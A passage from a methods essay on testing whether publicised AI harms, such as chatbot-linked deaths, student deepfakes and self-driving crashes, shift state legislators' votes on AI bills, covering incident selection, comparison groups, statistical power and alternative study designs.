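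Mengesha and colleagues warn that databases built from news reports contain too many dramatic events and too few harms that are slow or widely spread. This is a serious flaw for measuring risk, but it matters less for testing focusing events, which have to be publicised to have an effect. A researcher could include, for example, any death or serious injury allegedly involving AI that several national outlets covered in the same week. Setting this rule before looking at the votes would prevent the researcher from picking only the incidents that led to new laws.

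Each harm should be dated from when the public learned of it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found an average reporting delay of 170 days for incidents involving self-driving cars. Using the date of the crash would count many votes as responses to an event that legislators had not yet heard about.

### Who was exposed, and who was not

Most AI incidents don't happen in one particular district, as a shooting does. For a death linked to a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is the district where the victim lived, and for deepfakes of students it is the school's district. Self-driving car crashes are easier to place, and California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions.

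The type of incident studied also has to be rare enough that some districts have had none. Chen and Kappelman could not study ordinary shootings because at least one had occurred in 95% of lower-chamber districts and 99% of upper-chamber districts between 2019 and 2025. Deepfakes of students may become similarly common. If they do, counting every case would leave almost no districts for comparison, so a study would have to count only unusually serious or well-publicised cases.

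The best comparison group would be legislators of the same party, in the same state and chamber, whose districts had no such incident. But they will also have heard about a famous case, so, as in the gun study, the comparison would measure only the extra effect of having a victim in the district and would miss any shift that all legislators shared.

Few legislators have a long enough voting record on AI. The gun study required at least two scores from before a shooting and one from after it. Together with the study's other rules, this requirement excluded 41 affected legislators. State legislatures considered fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, so many legislators would not have two years of useful AI votes before an incident in 2024 or 2025.

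### How large an effect the study could detect

The gun study gives a rough idea of how many exposed legislators an AI study would need. Its main estimate had a standard error of 0.065 with 90 exposed legislators. Researchers usually want 80% power, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. At the usual 5% significance level, that requires an effect about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for 80% power).

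If the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of exposed legislators, n, then:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × 0.065 × √(90 ÷ n)

Dividing the result by 0.732, the standard deviation of the gun scores, expresses it relative to how widely legislators differ.

| Exposed legislators | Standard error | Smallest detectable effect | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.065 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
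| 20 | 0.138 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 1,250 | 0.017 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

With 20 exposed legislators, an average shift of 0.39 could mean that about eight moved a full point and the other 12 did not move. A study this small could easily miss a real effect, so a null result would be weak evidence that there is none. The last row shows roughly what a study would need to detect an effect as small as the one Elliott and colleagues found among US senators after deadly disasters.

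These figures are only a rough guide. AI scores would probably be noisier than gun scores because they would be based on fewer votes. Twenty legislators exposed to one incident also provide less information than twenty exposed to different incidents, because anything else that happened in that state at the same time would affect them all.

### Other designs

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by asking a narrower question or using something other than a score.

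| Design | What it could identify | Evidence for an effect | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two votes on nearly the same bill | Conversion | More opponents switch to yes among exposed legislators than among others | Opponents in both groups switch at the same low rate |
| Cosponsorship and amendments | Changes in effort and in support for specific rules | Former opponents sponsor strict bills or reject weakening amendments | Only existing supporters become more active |
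| Staggered state sessions | A national shift | Support for similar bills jumps in states that vote soon after the event | Support follows the same trend before and after |
| Local victims | The extra effect of a victim in the district | Local legislators move further than others in their party | Both groups move equally, and the estimate is precise |
| Randomised information | The effect of learning about an incident | Legislators who receive the information vote yes more often | No difference, even though many read it |

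Legislators often copy one another's bills, as ACLU and CNTR (2026) note in an analysis of 1,804 state and federal proposals on AI and automated decisions. But copying between states does little to show whether individual legislators have changed their positions, because different people vote on each version. The bills can also differ. Illinois followed California's and New York's frontier-model laws in 2026 but added mandatory audits, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

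Successive bills in one state are more useful, and Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists candidates in New York and California. Even these bills can change in important ways. Sidhu and colleagues report that an early version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, whereas the final version adopted California's definition. A researcher should also check why a bill was reintroduced, because if sponsors bring back only the bills that have gained support, the repeated votes will exaggerate how many legislators changed their minds.

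*Cosponsorship and amendments* can reveal differences that a unanimous final vote hides. Amendments are especially useful because members vote on one provision at a time, such as audits or age checks. Cosponsorship shows who is willing to be associated with a bill, though signing on requires little of them. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that one party still leads on some AI subjects, but a growing number, including companion chatbots, attract interest from both. A rise in bipartisan cosponsorship after an incident could be part of this wider trend, so researchers would need a comparison group.

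*Staggered sessions.* Legislatures vote at different times, so some will have voted on a chatbot bill just before a widely publicised death and others just after. Comparing those votes is the only one of these designs that could detect a shift shared by every legislator after a real event. There may be enough bills to try this. In 2026, companion-chatbot or similar laws passed in six states where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers, and in eight where Republicans did, according to Tech Policy Press. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota normally meet only every other year, so their votes could help show whether an effect lasts.

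The weakness is that states do not vote in random order. If leaders leave the most disputed bills until the end of a session, support will fall late in the year regardless of the news. A researcher could check for this by repeating the analysis with invented event dates and with bills on unrelated subjects.

A test based on local victims would be closest to the gun study. Most homes have one state representative and one state senator, so finding 20 exposed legislators would require about ten well-publicised cases. Families also decide whether to sue or speak to the press, and those who do may live in different kinds of districts from those who don't. Interviews could help explain why a legislator changed position, but only about 21% of the affected California legislators agreed to one for the gun study.

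*Randomised information.* An experiment would solve the comparison problem because chance decides who receives the information. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more likely to support stricter rules and even a complete stop to AI development. But the participants were members of the public, who did not answer to donors or party leaders. Schiff and Schiff randomised emails to state legislators, but measured their interest rather than their votes.

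An experiment could send half of the legislators an accurate account of an incident shortly before a vote, then compare how the two halves voted. Legislators would not need to reply, but many would need to read the account. Suppose the experiment included 7,355 legislators, the number Jacobson and colleagues emailed for their survey, and all of them later voted on similar AI bills. If 84% would have voted yes anyway, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 2.4 percentage points or more. If only one in ten recipients opened the email, support among those readers would have to rise by 24 points to produce that difference, but it could rise by at most 16 points from 84%.

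The researchers would do better to arrange briefings that most legislators attend and to choose bills likely to divide the chamber. Even then, they would be testing only the effect of information. A real incident also brings press coverage, angry constituents and pressure from party leaders, any of which might change a vote when the facts alone would not.
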